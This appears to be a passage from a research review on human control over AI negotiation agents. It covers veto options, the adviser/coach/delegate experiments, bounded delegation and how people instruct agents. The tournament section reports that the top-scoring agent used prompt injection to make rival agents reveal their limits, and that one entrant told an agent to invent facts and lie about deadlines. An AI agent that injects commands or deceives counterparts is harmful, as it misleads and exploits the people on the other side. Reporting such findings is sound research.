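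Yang did find signs of such relief in students' ratings of the other side's cooperativeness and the general atmosphere. In the high-conflict pairs, these ratings averaged 4.21 out of 7 among students who used the support system and about 5 among those with either kind of agent. In the low-conflict pairs, students who used the support system gave the highest ratings, with an average of 5.79. Using an agent may therefore make a negotiation less unpleasant when interests clash, but also less enjoyable when both sides can gain. Yang did not include a group that bargained without any decision support, so the experiment cannot show whether using an agent makes people less anxious than negotiating alone.

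### Felt control and satisfaction

Wang, Lim and Guo (2009), in *Negotiator Satisfaction in NSS-Facilitated Negotiation*, studied what makes people satisfied after they negotiate with software. They also recruited 130 students, had them bargain over turbochargers with three versions of ProNeg, and analysed 116 sets of answers. The two studies may share participants, so they may not be independent.

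Wang and colleagues estimated how strongly students' satisfaction depended on several factors at once. Each factor's path coefficient estimates how many standard deviations satisfaction rises when that factor is one standard deviation higher and the others stay the same. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary.) Felt control had the largest coefficient, at 0.388, followed by perceived fairness at 0.302. The points a student won had a coefficient of only 0.137, too small to distinguish from zero. Whether the result beat the student's own expectations mattered a little more than the points did.

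From this, the researchers conclude that a fully automatic agent may be wrong for some negotiations and that a semi-automatic one might suit people better. But they pooled the users of all three systems and did not report whether satisfaction differed between them. They found that satisfied people also felt in control, whichever system they used.

They also mention an older behavioural experiment, run by Beth Jones in 1988. In high-conflict negotiations, her participants tended to ignore a computer's suggestions in favour of their own solutions. Like the people who bet on themselves in a quiz, they kept the decision even though the results were often worse, but they may simply have thought their own ideas were better.

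### Buying travel insurance through an agent

Yang changed several features of the software at once, so the results do not show which ones people missed. Yu isolated one of the simplest forms of control, the veto option. A veto is an obvious safeguard for an agent that negotiates alone, because it takes little of the user's time and does not interrupt the bargaining.

The participants were students in a large online course at a North American university, who earned a bonus mark for taking part. They had to buy travel insurance for an imagined holiday in Alaska. Each student told an agent how important each part of the policy was, which terms were unacceptable, and whether to concede early, late or at a steady rate. The student could then fine-tune the concession plan with sliders. The agent bargained for fifteen minutes with several automated insurance dealers, while the student could follow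 the offers on the screen or close the page and come back later.

Yu varied two features independently, creating four groups of students. The first was whether students could veto the agreement the agent brought back. The second was whether the agent commented while students gave it instructions, describing the possible consequences of a choice, such as a strict limit ruling out more of the available offers. Yu expected the veto to increase felt control. The comments were meant to help people make informed decisions, but Yu expected them to reduce felt control because the agent would be influencing its user.

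Of the 386 students who registered, 178 finished the task, and Yu analysed the answers of 152. The students rated statements on the seven-point scale Yang had used.

| What Yu measured | Sample statement | Statements kept |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced control | "I felt control over the decisions made by the agent." | 7 of 15 |
| Trust in the agent | "I felt secure about relying on this agent to trade." | 5 of 9 |
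| Satisfaction with the outcome | "I was satisfied with the achieved outcome." | 4 of 4 |
| Feeling restricted | "The agent limited my choice of possible approaches for this task." | 3 of 6 |
| Mental effort | "The trading task using this software agent was too complex." | 3 of 6 |

Yu developed the scale for experienced control because earlier scales measured something else, such as the conditions that make control possible. The statements covered Averill's three kinds of control. In three rounds of tests, small groups of researchers sorted the statements by what they seemed to measure, and Yu revised the statements until the groups mostly agreed. Yu then dropped statements that did not fit the statistical pattern of the rest, including almost all those about understanding the agent, such as "It was clear to me how the agent made its choices." Yang had also found that statements about understanding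 formed a separate group. People can evidently understand an agent without feeling that they influence it, so a single score for "control" can combine two different things.

The veto had no significant effect on how much control people felt, how restricted they felt or how much effort they reported. The comments made people feel somewhat more restricted, but did not significantly change felt control either. Yu describes a chain of effects in which the comments made people feel restricted, which made the task seem harder, which reduced felt control. Each link is statistically significant. But multiplying the links, using the correlations Yu reports, gives felt control at most about a twentieth of a standard deviation lower in people who received comments than in people who did not, a difference too small for any user to notice.

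Felt control was nevertheless closely related to how people judged their agents.

| Link in Yu's model | Path coefficient |
|---|---|
| Felt control to satisfaction with the outcome | 0.627 |
| Felt control to trust in the agent | 0.387 |
| Felt control to perceived usefulness | 0.253 |
| Trust to intention to use the agent again | 0.390 |
| Satisfaction to intention to use, including indirect effects | 0.287 |
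| Usefulness to intention to use | 0.165 |

A student who felt one standard deviation more in control than another trusted the agent 0.387 standard deviations more, if the other factors in the model were equal. Yu concludes that people judge a negotiation agent less as a tool than as a partner in a relationship, because trust was the best predictor of whether they would use it again. The choice of statements in the trust scale weakens this conclusion. Three of the five remaining statements were about feeling secure, comfortable or content relying on the agent, and someone who is comfortable relying on an agent will naturally say that she would use it. Yu had dropped other statements, including those about whether the agent was competent.

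### Why the veto made so little difference

People who felt in control trusted their agents more, but giving people more control did not make them feel more in control. Only seven students used the veto, roughly a tenth of those who had it. The thesis is inconsistent about which groups had the veto, so the total is either 66 or 76.

Yu suggests that many students did not need a veto because they were happy with the deal. This is plausible, since they had already ruled out the worst policies by telling the agent their limits. A veto gives people extra protection only if the agent makes a mistake, their instructions are wrong or they change their minds.

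Students may also have preferred a mediocre policy to none. Refusing the agreement gave them a score of zero, with no further bargaining. They might have felt more in control if they could have sent the agent back to try again, but Yu did not test that option.

Both explanations account for why few people used the veto. They account less well for why having it did not affect how people felt, because an unused right can still be reassuring. The tenant may feel less anxious knowing that she can refuse the lease, even if she signs it.

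Yu also suggests that the result of the negotiation may have hidden the effect of the veto. People with worse results felt less in control, and those who used the veto were presumably unhappy with their deals and ended up with nothing. But only seven people used it, too few to hide much of an effect. If each of them felt two points less in control because of the veto, the average of a group of 76 would fall by only 0.18 points.

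The experiment's design may matter more. The students answered the questions about feeling restricted before the bargaining started, and the veto could be used only after it ended, so the veto could have affected their answers only if they already knew about it and had it in mind. They also had little to worry about, because the holiday was imaginary and they received their bonus mark for taking part. People may value a veto more when an agent can make real commitments for them, such as a year's rent.

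The experiment may also have been too small. With about 75 people on each side of a comparison, researchers have a good chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation but can easily miss a smaller one. More than half of those who registered never finished, and Yu does not know why. If some left because they disliked handing the task to an agent, the students who remained were probably less likely to care about a veto than those who left.

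The result seems to conflict with the forecasting experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people were much more willing to use a statistical model if they could adjust its forecast by two points. But those participants could choose whether to use the model, while Yu's students had to use the agent. Yu tested the veto's effect on felt control, effort and restriction, not on willingness to use an agent. A veto might persuade a hesitant person to delegate without changing how much control she feels once the agent is working.

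### Does feeling in control create trust?

Yu recommends that designers try to increase users' felt control, arguing that this will make people trust and accept agents. This assumes that felt control causes trust. But neither the veto nor the comments measurably changed felt control, so the link between felt control and trust comes from differences among students that the experiment did not create. For instance, some students may trust technology in general and also feel confident about controlling it.

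Another problem is that the students rated their control, trust and satisfaction after they had seen the result, and a good result seems to have improved their view of everything else. Those who got better deals reported that the task had taken less mental effort, although they had done nearly all the work before the bargaining began. Yu acknowledges that this looks like a bias. The same bias could make students who got a cheap policy remember having been in control.

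Some of the seven statements about experienced control also mix control with success. One was "I felt that I made the agent make good decisions for me." Another was about whether people had made the agent behave in favour of their interests. People who were disappointed with the deal would find it hard to agree with either, however much influence they had over the agent. This probably inflates the coefficient of 0.627 between experienced control and satisfaction, though it is impossible to say by how much. Trust has less to do with the deal itself, so its smaller coefficient may be less inflated.

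The best evidence that felt control has a causal effect still comes from work on human agents. *Value from Control* varied how much control principals felt they had, and this changed how they valued the negotiation, but it measured subjective value rather than trust. A similar experiment with software agents could give everyone the same deal and vary only how involved they felt. If participants who felt more involved also trusted the agent more, the deal could not be the reason.

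Even if the effect is real, designers could misuse it. Since people can feel in control of things they cannot influence, a company could add a slider that makes users feel involved but hardly affects the bargaining. Yu's veto, by contrast, protected students from any deal they disliked but did not make them feel more in control. A tenant who judges an agent by how much control she feels might therefore prefer one with the slider to one that lets her refuse the lease.

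## Choosing between an AI adviser, coach and delegate

Yang and Yu gave each student one program and asked how it felt to use, so neither could show which kind of help people would pick after trying several. In the *Choose Your Agent* experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave the same people an AI adviser, an AI coach and an AI delegate in turn, and let them decide before every move whether to use it. Afterwards, more people preferred the adviser than any other option, but groups earned the most when they had access to the delegate. The researchers conclude that what people prefer differs from what serves them best, though whether this holds depends on how much the delegate helped and whom it helped.

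### A game of trading chips

The researchers recruited 324 people online and analysed the 243 whose groups of three finished the whole session. Qian, Zhu and colleagues had designed the game for *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) and tested it on people without AI help.

Each player starts with ten chips in each of four colours, green, red, blue and purple. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. Each of the other colours has a different value for each player, between 10 cents and $1, and players know only their own values. On each turn, one player offers chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, the computer picks one of them at random. The game ends after nine turns, three for each player, and everyone keeps any value their chips have gained.

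Suppose Ann values a blue chip at 20 cents, Ben at 90 cents and Carl at 30 cents, and all three value a green chip at 50 cents. Ann offers eight blue chips for six green ones. She would give up chips worth $1.60 to her and get chips worth $3.00, a gain of $1.40. Ben would give up $3.00 and get $7.20, a gain of $4.20. Carl would lose 60 cents, so he declines and Ann trades with Ben. If Ann had offered one blue chip for one green chip, she would have gained 30 cents and Ben 40 cents. Each player makes only three offers, so those who swap one chip at a time miss most of the possible gain.

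The adviser, coach and delegate all ran on the same language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The adviser recommended an offer or an answer and gave its reasons, and the player could send the recommendation, change it or ignore it. The coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. The delegate made the move itself, and the player could read its reasons but could not change or veto the move.

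Every group played one game with each kind of help, in random order, and all three members had access to the same kind. Players did not have to use it and could not see when the others did. Participants received $10 plus their average gain across the three games, about $4.50.

The delegate had much less power than an agent that handles a whole negotiation, such as one that arranges a lease from a tenant's instructions. The delegate made one move and then the player chose again, so someone who wanted it to play an entire game had to pick it nine times.

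### What people said they wanted and what they used

After the last game, the researchers asked participants which kind of help they would use if they played again, and why. Participants could also choose no help.

| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred it for another game | 44.0% | 15.2% | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Used it for their own offers | 54.9% | 43.4% | 48.5% | – |
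| Used it to answer others' offers | 28.5% | 27.3% | 26.4% | – |

More than twice as many people preferred the adviser as preferred the delegate, although they had used the two almost equally. Of the nine decisions in a game, they used the adviser for about 37%, the delegate for about 34% and the coach for about 33%.

The survey exaggerates small differences, because each person had to name one favourite. The adviser would have won every vote even if everyone had liked it only slightly better than the delegate. The answers also had no consequences, since there was no fourth game. During the games, people chose only between the AI they had and playing unaided. How often they used each type shows that they were nearly as willing to hand over a move as to ask for advice on it, at least when they could take back control on the next turn.

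People may also want help with some decisions more than others. Whether the AI was an adviser, coach or delegate, players used it far more often to make offers than to answer them. Their use of it for offers stayed fairly steady during the games, while their use for answers fell. Making a good offer requires guessing what two other people want, while a player answering one only has to work out whether she would gain. A tenant might likewise want an agent to draft her opening bid but prefer to judge the landlord's reply herself.

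Control was only one of the reasons participants gave in writing for their preferences. The researchers had a language model sort the reasons into four categories and checked the results by hand. Those who preferred the adviser most often said it was effective, though many also mentioned control or ease of use. One wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." People who preferred the delegate mostly valued the effort it saved them, and those who preferred the coach mostly thought it improved their play.

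Control and trust, which the researchers put in a single category, came up most among the people who wanted no AI at all. One of these participants distrusted AI and added, "I feel I can make better decisions on my own." That comment expresses doubt about the AI's skill, but the same category would also include someone who simply enjoys deciding.

Overconfidence does not seem to explain why these people refused help. Before the games, they rated their confidence at 3.63 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.19 among those who later preferred the adviser and 4.25 among those who preferred the delegate. They found the games less mentally demanding than the others did, so they may have felt less need for help. People who trusted AI more before playing used it more, but the correlation was about 0.25, so trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in use.

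### What the delegate added

To compare games with different chip values, the researchers divided each group's total gain by the largest gain it could have made without leaving anyone worse off. A score of 1 would mean the players had found every worthwhile trade. The researchers used Qian and colleagues' results for the score without AI.

| Help available | Group score | Difference from no AI | p-value | Corrected p-value |
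|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.537 | – | – | – |
| Adviser | 0.543 | 0.006 | 0.888 | 1.00 |
| Coach | 0.563 | 0.026 | 0.506 | 1.00 |
| Delegate | 0.621 | 0.084 | 0.033 | 0.10 |

Groups with the delegate gained about 16% more than groups without AI. If the delegate had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear about 3% of the time. But the researchers made three comparisons, which made it more likely that at least one would show a large difference by chance. When they corrected for this, the figure rose to 10%, above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

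These scores cover everyone who had access to the delegate, including people who never let it make an offer. In the latest version of the paper, Zhu and colleagues add an estimate that adjusts for this. The average player's score rose by 0.028, a third of the group's increase, and 64.6% of players let the delegate make at least one offer. If those players caused the whole increase and received all of it, they gained an average of 0.028 / 0.646 = 0.043 each.

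The adjustment makes the gain look larger but no more certain, because the margin of error grows by the same proportion. It also assumes that people who did not delegate gained nothing, which the experiment's results contradict. Non-users in the delegate games scored 0.218 on average and users 0.201, compared with 0.179 for players without AI. The researchers acknowledge that the 0.043 mixes the effects of a person's own delegation and delegation by the other two players.

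On these figures, about half of the total gain went to people who never delegated an offer. Zhu and colleagues describe the delegate as a "market maker" that creates better opportunities for everyone. It tended to propose large, uneven trades, such as Ann's eight blue chips for six green ones. Players who accepted its offers gained more than those who accepted offers people made themselves. The player it represented made slightly less per trade on average, because the delegate gave up some of the gain to get the offer accepted.

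The researchers warn that people chose whether to delegate, so users and non-users may already have differed. Good traders, for instance, may have seen no need for the delegate and would have scored well anyway, while players who were losing may have turned to it for help. Either would make non-users look better off even if other players' delegates had no effect on them. The non-users' advantage over players without AI was also uncertain, with a p-value of 0.054 before correction and 0.16 after.

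Two results complicate the idea of a market maker. If the delegate's offers benefited the other players, those who received more of them should have gained more, but the researchers found no significant relationship. They suggest that the presence of such offers in the game matters, not their number. They also found that trades without AI on either side brought larger gains in the delegate games than in the adviser or coach games. Players may have copied the delegate's bolder offers, but the chip values in those games may also have happened to allow better trades, or the groups may have brought bolder habits from an earlier game.

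### The human filter

The adviser and the delegate used the same model and mostly the same instructions, yet only the delegate clearly raised group scores. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to people editing or ignoring the AI's suggestions, which removed the unusual offers that would have brought the largest gains. They call this a human filter in the latest version of their paper.

People filtered much of what the adviser and coach recommended, but they could not filter anything with the delegate. They sent the adviser's recommended offer unchanged 70.6% of the time. But with the coach, they kept their original offer 69.5% of the time and their original answer to someone else's offer 96% of the time, even when the coach recommended something else.

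But editing alone cannot explain the difference in scores. People asked the adviser for help with 54.9% of their offers and sent 70.6% of its recommendations unchanged. About 39% of all offers in the adviser games were therefore entirely the AI's, compared with 48.5% in the delegate games. If every AI offer were equally valuable, the adviser should have produced about four fifths of the delegate's gain, or 0.067, but it produced 0.006.

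The filter could still explain the result if people mostly changed the best offers, which is plausible because those offers often look strange. Ann doesn't know that Ben values blue chips at 90 cents, so if the adviser tells her to give eight chips for six, she may think it's a bad bargain and offer one for one instead. Chance could also explain much of the shortfall, since the margin of error around the adviser's score was wide.

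The coach's results fit the theory less well. Players changed their offers after only about 13% of turns in the coach games, yet these groups did no worse than those with the adviser. In the first version of the paper, the researchers suggest that people think harder when they must draft a move before getting feedback, but the scores are too close to confirm this.

In the latest version, the acceptance rate among players with access to the adviser was 40.3% when they used it and 49.8% when they did not. These figures probably show how often other players accepted their offers, because there are 729 cases for each kind of help, which is exactly the number of offers players made and half the number of answers they gave. If so, offers made with the adviser's help were turned down more often, which would help explain why the adviser brought so little benefit. The researchers now interpret the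 difference as another sign of filtering, in which people who had seen the AI's reasoning became choosier about the offers they received. But if the figures measure other players' responses, they are not evidence of that.

### Did people prefer what served them worse?

The claim that they did rests mainly on comparing the adviser with the delegate, which doesn't require the earlier study. The two group scores differ by 0.078. A rough calculation from the spread of group scores gives a standard error of about 0.03, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The evidence that the delegate beats the adviser is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that the delegate beats having no AI.

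The comparison with no AI has other weaknesses. Zhu and colleagues say that recruitment and pay were identical in the two studies, but Qian and colleagues report paying $4 plus a bonus for two games in half an hour. Participants in the later study received $10 plus a bonus for three games in nearly an hour. Groups also did slightly better in their third game, scoring 0.611 compared with about 0.556 in each of the first two. That improvement was not statistically significant, but if it was real, practice accounts for about 0.02 of the delegate's 0.084 gain, because participants in the earlier study played only two games. In the latest version of their paper, Zhu and colleagues advise caution in comparing the studies.

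The size of the gain is also odd, because groups of people who delegated fewer than half of their offers scored 0.621, while the AI scored only 0.595 in simulated games where it played all three roles. People and AI may do better together than AI alone, or the delegate groups may have been lucky.

Even if the gain is real, participants could hardly have noticed it. An average player scored 0.026 higher with the delegate than with the adviser, worth roughly 60 cents a game at these stakes. Participants had played only one game with each, and their results depended heavily on which chips they and the other players happened to value. The researchers also deliberately did not tell them that the AI outperformed people. Participants who preferred the adviser were therefore not knowingly giving up 60 cents for control.

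Players may also have had good reason to make their own offers while wanting others to delegate. Non-users in the delegate games earned more than users. If everyone who trades with a delegate benefits, each player can enjoy that benefit without using one. A group can therefore lose by avoiding the delegate even though no member would gain much by choosing it. Self-selection makes it impossible to tell whether this happened in these games. The researchers asked people what they would like to use themselves, not what they would like their whole group to use.

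Time pressure may also have discouraged some people from using the coach. Players had 60 seconds for each offer, and the AI took 10.55 seconds on average to reply. A player who used the coach had to draft an offer, wait, read the comments and perhaps redraft, which the researchers estimate took 35 to 40 seconds. The delegate required no further work after it replied, so players might have chosen the adviser and the coach even more often if they had had more time for each offer.

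The delegate also differed from the adviser in more than one way. Players could not edit its offer or stop it, and they saw its reasons only when it was too late to act on them. Some players who preferred the adviser may have wanted to shape every offer, while others may have been content to let the AI act if they could stop an obvious mistake, but the survey recorded both groups simply as preferring the adviser.

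Zhu and colleagues recognise that people's preference may reflect algorithm aversion or uncertainty about the AI's skill instead of a control premium. They point out that people who trusted AI beforehand used it more, and that those who refused it often mentioned trust. Researchers could help separate these explanations by comparing people's choices with and without information about the AI's performance, as Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf did with their algorithm.

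The researchers also defend the human filter on social grounds. Outside the laboratory, people bargain with landlords, colleagues and suppliers they will meet again, and a cautious offer that looks fair may preserve a relationship worth more than the gain from one trade. In the earlier study, Qian and colleagues found that people tended to ask for about as many chips as they gave, and many described fairness or cooperation as part of their strategy. The most successful traders in that study were purpose-built programs, which asked for more than they gave and were often refused, but still captured 74% to 80% of the possible gain when they played one another. The researchers doubt that this style would work where people need to trust each other.

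This defence applies better to a lease than to the chip game. A tenant may later be glad she did not push for every dollar, because she relies on the landlord for repairs. But caution cannot protect a relationship if people misjudge what the other person wants. In the chip game, the delegate's offers were generous to the people who accepted them, and a player who replaced such an offer with an even swap often made the trade worse for both sides, even if it looked fair.

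### When the other side knows

A delegate's advantage may also depend on other people not knowing that an AI made the offer. Players in *Choose Your Agent* could not see this, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the benefits might disappear if they could. People might become suspicious of the offers or bargain more defensively.

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, tested how people treat opponents they believe to be AI. Their 2,234 participants played in groups of three and divided 12 points in each round. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, although people made all the decisions, and players did not know which label the others saw for them.

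In groups with both labels, players whom the others saw as AI earned about 18% less per round. Most of the loss came from getting smaller shares of the deals they joined, and the rest from being left out of deals. They also received smaller opening offers. When human-labelled players faced one opponent of each kind, they offered an average of 3.33 points to the "human" and 2.39 to the "AI".

The gap in earnings was £0.160 a round among participants who read that the AI was acting independently and £0.148 among those who read that it was acting for a person. The experiment could not rule out a modest difference between the two groups, but people evidently did not treat the AI much better when a human would bear the loss.

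The 18% penalty is about as large as the 16% gain from access to the delegate. The two figures come from games that differ too much for one to be subtracted from the other, and in the chip game a player who refuses a good trade also hurts herself. Still, the comparison suggests a practical reason to prefer an adviser. A tenant with an adviser sends the messages herself, so the landlord sees an offer from a person. She may get worse terms for the same offer if a delegate sends it and has to identify itself as an AI.

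### A delegate that waits before acting

Zhu and colleagues propose a role for AI that falls between adviser and delegate. In the first version of their paper, they mentioned a "veto window" only as an idea for further research. The latest version includes a technical design, which they call bounded delegation.

The user sets limits, which in the chip game would be the smallest gain for which the agent may trade, the largest number of chips it may offer at once, and any colours it must never give away. The user can also add general instructions, such as avoiding aggressive trades. The agent then chooses an offer and sends it if the user does nothing during a countdown, which lasts 15 seconds by default and can be set between 5 and 30.

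Because a language model may break its instructions, a separate conventional program checks every offer against the numerical limits and blocks any that exceed them. A tenant could use the same setup to enforce her $1,550 limit or to stop her agent from discussing a two-year lease. She would then have 15 seconds to stop each message that passed the check.

Letting the tenant stop an offer before the landlord sees it is a better safeguard than the veto in Yu's travel-insurance experiment, which students could use only after the agent had finished bargaining. The tenant gives nothing away by stopping the offer, and she doesn't have to choose between a mediocre lease and no lease, because the agent can draft another.

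The proposal relies on people leaving most offers alone. A busy or unsure player has to act to send an offer suggested by an adviser, whereas with a veto window the AI's offer goes out unless she stops it. More of the AI's bold offers would probably go out, for the same reason that people tend to keep default settings. But if players are alarmed by the offers that would earn them the most, they may veto exactly those, and human filtering would again limit their earnings.

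Nobody in the experiment used a veto window, so there is no evidence yet that it would make delegation more popular or preserve its gains. The design may also poorly suit someone who wants an agent so that she can stop thinking about a negotiation, since she would have to watch a series of countdowns. If she stops watching, she loses the protection without deciding to. The limits work less well when values are unclear. In the chip game, a program can calculate exactly what each trade is worth to the player, but a tenant's agent has only the figures she gave it, which may not reflect her plan to change jobs.

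### Better information without giving up control

An experiment with rental negotiations shows that some kinds of AI help can improve people's results while they make every offer themselves, even though the human filter might make it seem that people must step aside to get the full benefit of AI.

Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *From Overload to Convergence*, asked 32 people to play a tenant negotiating with an AI landlord running on GPT-4. They bargained over one, three, five or seven issues, each with seven possible outcomes. A private table showed how many points each outcome was worth to them. The landlord had its own table and instructions to maximise its own points. Participants could earn a bonus of up to $30 for good results.

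On each issue, the outcome with the highest combined score was hard to guess. One issue was which utilities the rent covered. The tenant got 110 points and the landlord 20 if the landlord paid for everything, compared with 5 and 95 if the landlord paid for nothing. The combined score was highest, at 135, when the landlord covered utilities and cleaning, which gave the tenant 100 and the landlord 35. The obvious compromise, in the middle of the list, totaled only 120. With seven issues, a tenant had to look for seven such outcomes while remembering what the landlord had already offered.

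Participants first completed four negotiations without help, one for each number of issues. They then completed four more with a visual aid beside the chat. It showed a grid with a row for each issue and a square for each outcome. Brighter green squares marked outcomes that the tenant would like and the landlord seemed likely to accept. A coloured bar showed how far the range of likely agreements had narrowed and which side it favoured.

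The aid used the landlord's offers to estimate what the landlord wanted, but it never told the tenant what to offer. At the start, it treated all seven outcomes on an issue as equally likely to suit the landlord. If a consistent landlord then proposed the fourth outcome, the program gave that outcome a weight of 0.8, its two neighbours 0.4 each, and the other four 0.1 each. Dividing by the total of 2 gives probabilities of 40%, 20% and 5% respectively. The program updated the estimate in the same way after later offers, and also marked down outcomes outside the range of the landlord's past proposals.

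Without the aid, people's results held steady with three issues, then fell sharply with five and again with seven. With the aid, they did not fall significantly. The aid made almost no difference with one issue, but with seven it brought agreements 12.4 points closer to the best available trade-offs. Participants using the aid also needed fewer turns, reported less mental effort and felt more confident. The paper is inconsistent about whether the conversations became shorter or longer.

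Everyone used the aid after four unaided negotiations with the same landlord. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai chose this order because using the aid first might have changed how people bargained without it. Practice could therefore explain part of the improvement, including the larger improvement with five and seven issues, where people had more to learn. A group that completed all eight negotiations without the aid would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice.

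The researchers say that the aid preserved human control, which is true in the sense that participants wrote every offer. But they measured effort, confidence, satisfaction and ease of use, and did not ask people how much control they felt. They also did not test an agent that bargained for the tenant, so a delegate might have done even better.

The chip-game adviser gave people a finished offer that they often had no way to check, and they changed many of the offers that looked wrong. The rental aid showed tenants where the landlord might agree and left them to work out the offer. People may find it easier to act on information about the other side than on a recommendation they don't understand. The settings also differed, since the tenants had up to 15 minutes and faced a single AI opponent, while the chip traders had a minute per offer and faced two people. An experiment that gave some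 tenants the grid, some a recommended offer and some a delegate could show whether tenants need to give up control to get a better lease.

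## Instructing an agent and letting it bargain alone

A tenant who delegates without a veto option can control her agent only through the instructions she gives it at the start. Unlike the players in Zhu and colleagues' chip game, she cannot take back control after each move.

Researchers have had hundreds of people instruct agents in this way and then let the agents bargain with one another. The results show fairly clearly how much the instructions affect a deal. They are weaker evidence about whether people like bargaining this way, because most participants had no other option.

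### One car and hundreds of instructions

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write instructions for AI agents that haggled over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents had $4,000 to divide. If they failed to agree, neither side gained anything. Each participant wrote a "strategic playbook" for a buyer's agent and another for a seller's agent, and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting them.

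Each participant's bonus was a thousandth of the average surplus her two agents won. For example, she received $1.75 if her buyer's agent paid $19,500 on average, for a surplus of $2,500, and her seller's agent got $19,000, for a surplus of $1,000. Because everyone had the same goal, differences in taste could not explain differences in results. If the agents had pursued that goal, who wrote the instructions should hardly have mattered, and results would have varied only because a language model can give different replies to the same text.

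The outcome depended heavily on who wrote the instructions. eLLMo, a company that sells simulated shoppers, summarizes the research in *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*. According to the summary, 299 people wrote instructions, and differences in who wrote the two sets of instructions accounted for about 73% of the variation in how the agents divided the surplus. In the analysis by Imas and colleagues, the wording of the instructions accounted for 63% of the variation, but the writers' individual characteristics accounted for only about 17%. Better models made little difference. The researchers call the ability to make an agent pursue one's own goal "machine fluency".

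The 73% covers the writers on both sides, so even a tenant who writes excellent instructions still depends on the landlord's instructions to the other agent. Because one side's gain was the other's loss, some agents had to do badly, and their poor results do not prove that they misunderstood their instructions.

Another 304 people bargained over the same car themselves. eLLMo reports that the variance of the results was 16.5% higher with agents, which means that a typical result was only about 8% further from the average. The share of deals that split the surplus equally changed much more, from about 35% between people to about 14% between agents. Among sellers, women did worse than men when they bargained themselves, but women's agents did better than men's, although the agents weren't told who had instructed them.

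An agent can therefore reflect the person who wrote its instructions without doing what she wants. The participants all had the same reason to win as much money as possible, yet their habits affected the instructions they wrote. *Agentic Interactions* uses the term "specification hazard" for a related danger. Instructions, like a contract, cannot cover every situation, and the agent may fill the gaps in ways the writer did not intend. The tenant faces a greater risk of this than the participants did, because she has to convey her own priorities as well as her wish for a low price.

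An agent could ask the tenant questions, as Anthropic's model did in Project Deal, so that the result depends less on what she writes. But an interview only helps with the points it covers, so the agent would still have to ask whether she might change jobs.

### What worked in a negotiation tournament

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a contest in which people could give their agents any strategy they liked. The 278 entrants came from more than 40 countries and ranged from students to professionals. They practised on the sale of a lamp, saw how their agents did in bargaining over a table, and then revised their instructions for the final. In the final, each agent faced every other agent twice in each of three negotiations, over a chair, a lease and a job offer. Altogether, 451 agents took part in 180,098 negotiations.

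The organisers judged the agents on the value they won for themselves, the value they created for both sides, the impression they made on the other agent, and how quickly they finished. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that many entrants assumed a ruthless agent would do best. One entrant told an agent to invent facts and lie about deadlines, while another told an agent that it was really a therapist whose main goal was to build rapport.

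The researchers had a language model, GPT-4.5, rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warm agents won more points overall because they reached more deals, though they got slightly fewer points from deals that covered several terms. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but their negotiations ran longer, and long negotiations were more likely to fail.

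An earlier version of the paper, which covers about 120,000 negotiations, gives enough detail to estimate roughly how much warmth mattered in negotiations over several terms. The estimates below are for agents with a dominance score of 50.

| | Warmth score of 20 | Warmth score of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching a deal | 61% | 70% |
| Average points in all negotiations | 1,265 | 1,421 |
| Average points when there was a deal | 1,813 | 1,776 |

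Even so, warmth and dominance together explained less than 1% of the variation in points. This is compatible with the car experiment, since instructions differ in much more than tone. The entrants also chose how warm to make their agents, so the warm instructions may have been better in other ways. One entrant, whose instructions scored 0 for both warmth and dominance, told the agent to be the worst negotiator possible. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes setting an agent's warmth and dominance directly and in small steps, which would make it easier to isolate their effects.

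Warmth may also matter less to a tenant with nowhere else to live. Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, told Walsh that people with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even with someone cold or disrespectful. A landlord with many applicants could then do well with a ruthless agent.

The agent that did best overall had instructions to prepare before it bargained. It made private notes on its goals, its price limits and the other side's likely priorities. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations. An ordinary user could copy much of this approach but might not think to do so.

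The agent that won the most for itself used prompt injection, putting commands in its messages that made other agents reveal their bargaining positions. When an opponent then proposed anything less favourable than the position it had revealed, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" Other agents rated it among the worst 4% for the impression it left, which hurt its overall score.

If the landlord's agent did this to the tenant's agent, it could learn her $1,550 limit and hold out for exactly that rent on her preferred terms, leaving her no surplus. A rule against signing anything worse than $1,550 would not protect her, and a veto would help little because she would not know that her own agent had revealed her limit.

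### Fairness and deception at one remove

People may give an agent instructions they would not follow themselves. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch found that people who programmed an agent to act for them treated others more fairly than people who acted directly. *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Mell, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) explains that this effect appeared in several kinds of task, including negotiation.

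The software may have little to do with it. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) reports that de Melo's group got the same result when people stated in advance what they would do in each possible situation, with no mention of programming an agent. People may think more about what is fair when they decide beforehand than when they are reacting to the latest offer in a negotiation. If so, the tenant could get much of the benefit by writing down her replies before she talks to the landlord.

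Fernández Domingos and colleagues, however, cite three studies of negotiation or trading in which people designed agents that were more selfish than people usually are when they deal with each other directly. The fall in even splits in the car experiment fits this pattern.

The form of the instructions may explain some of the disagreement. People who tell an agent how to divide a sum must decide what the other person gets, while people who tell it to get the best price don't have to, and may not think about fairness at all. None of these studies compared the two kinds of instruction directly.

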